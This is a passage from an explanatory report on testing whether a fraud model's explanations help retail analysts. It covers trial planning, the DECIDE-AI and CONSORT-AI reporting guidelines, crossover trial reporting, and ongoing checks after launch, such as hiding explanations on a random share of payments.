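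The plan should also set the costs of mistakes in advance. Amarasinghe and colleagues set them partly by asking the analysts after the experiment had ended. Their choices seem sensible, but different costs could have changed which arm looked best. The plan should also say how the analysis will account for repeated decisions by the same analyst. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use mixed-effects models for this.

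A retailer could use two reporting guidelines from medicine. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small early studies of AI decision support in live clinical use. Researchers who follow it report how often users agreed with the system, why users departed from its advice, and how their use changed as they learned. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, extends the usual checklist for randomised trials to include the version of the AI, the skills its users need, how its output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of its errors. Neither guideline requires a comparison group that uses the system without explanations, so researchers can follow both and still be unable to isolate the effect of the explanations.

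For a crossover trial, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* adds the number and length of the periods, the order of the conditions, any washout, and the possibility of carryover. Arnup and colleagues cite a 2015 review which found that only 10% of cluster randomised crossover trials had properly allowed for both the clustering and the crossover when calculating their sample size.

### What to test again after the launch

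A good result applies to the model, analysts and mix of payments tested, and all of these will change. The retailer can keep measuring the effect by continuing to hide the explanation on a random 10% of payments. With 34,000 reviews every eight weeks, this would reliably detect an effect of about 1.7 points in that time, or about one point in six months. The retailer could also tell analysts that it sometimes mixes in old payments the model got wrong, and check whether they still catch the mistakes.

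| What changes | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Analysts expect the old model's mistakes | Fidelity test, silent run, and a simulation with the new model's mistakes |
| The analysts | New staff trust explanations too much, or experienced staff stop reading them | Practice with feedback, then the test on old mistakes |
| The payments | New kinds of fraud make the model wrong more often | Accuracy checks, and the comparison with payments whose explanation is hidden |

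A minor update to the model may need only the fidelity test and a short silent run. If the new version makes different mistakes, though, the retailer should repeat the randomised comparison even if overall accuracy has improved. An explanation that helped analysts catch the old mistakes may make the new ones look convincing.
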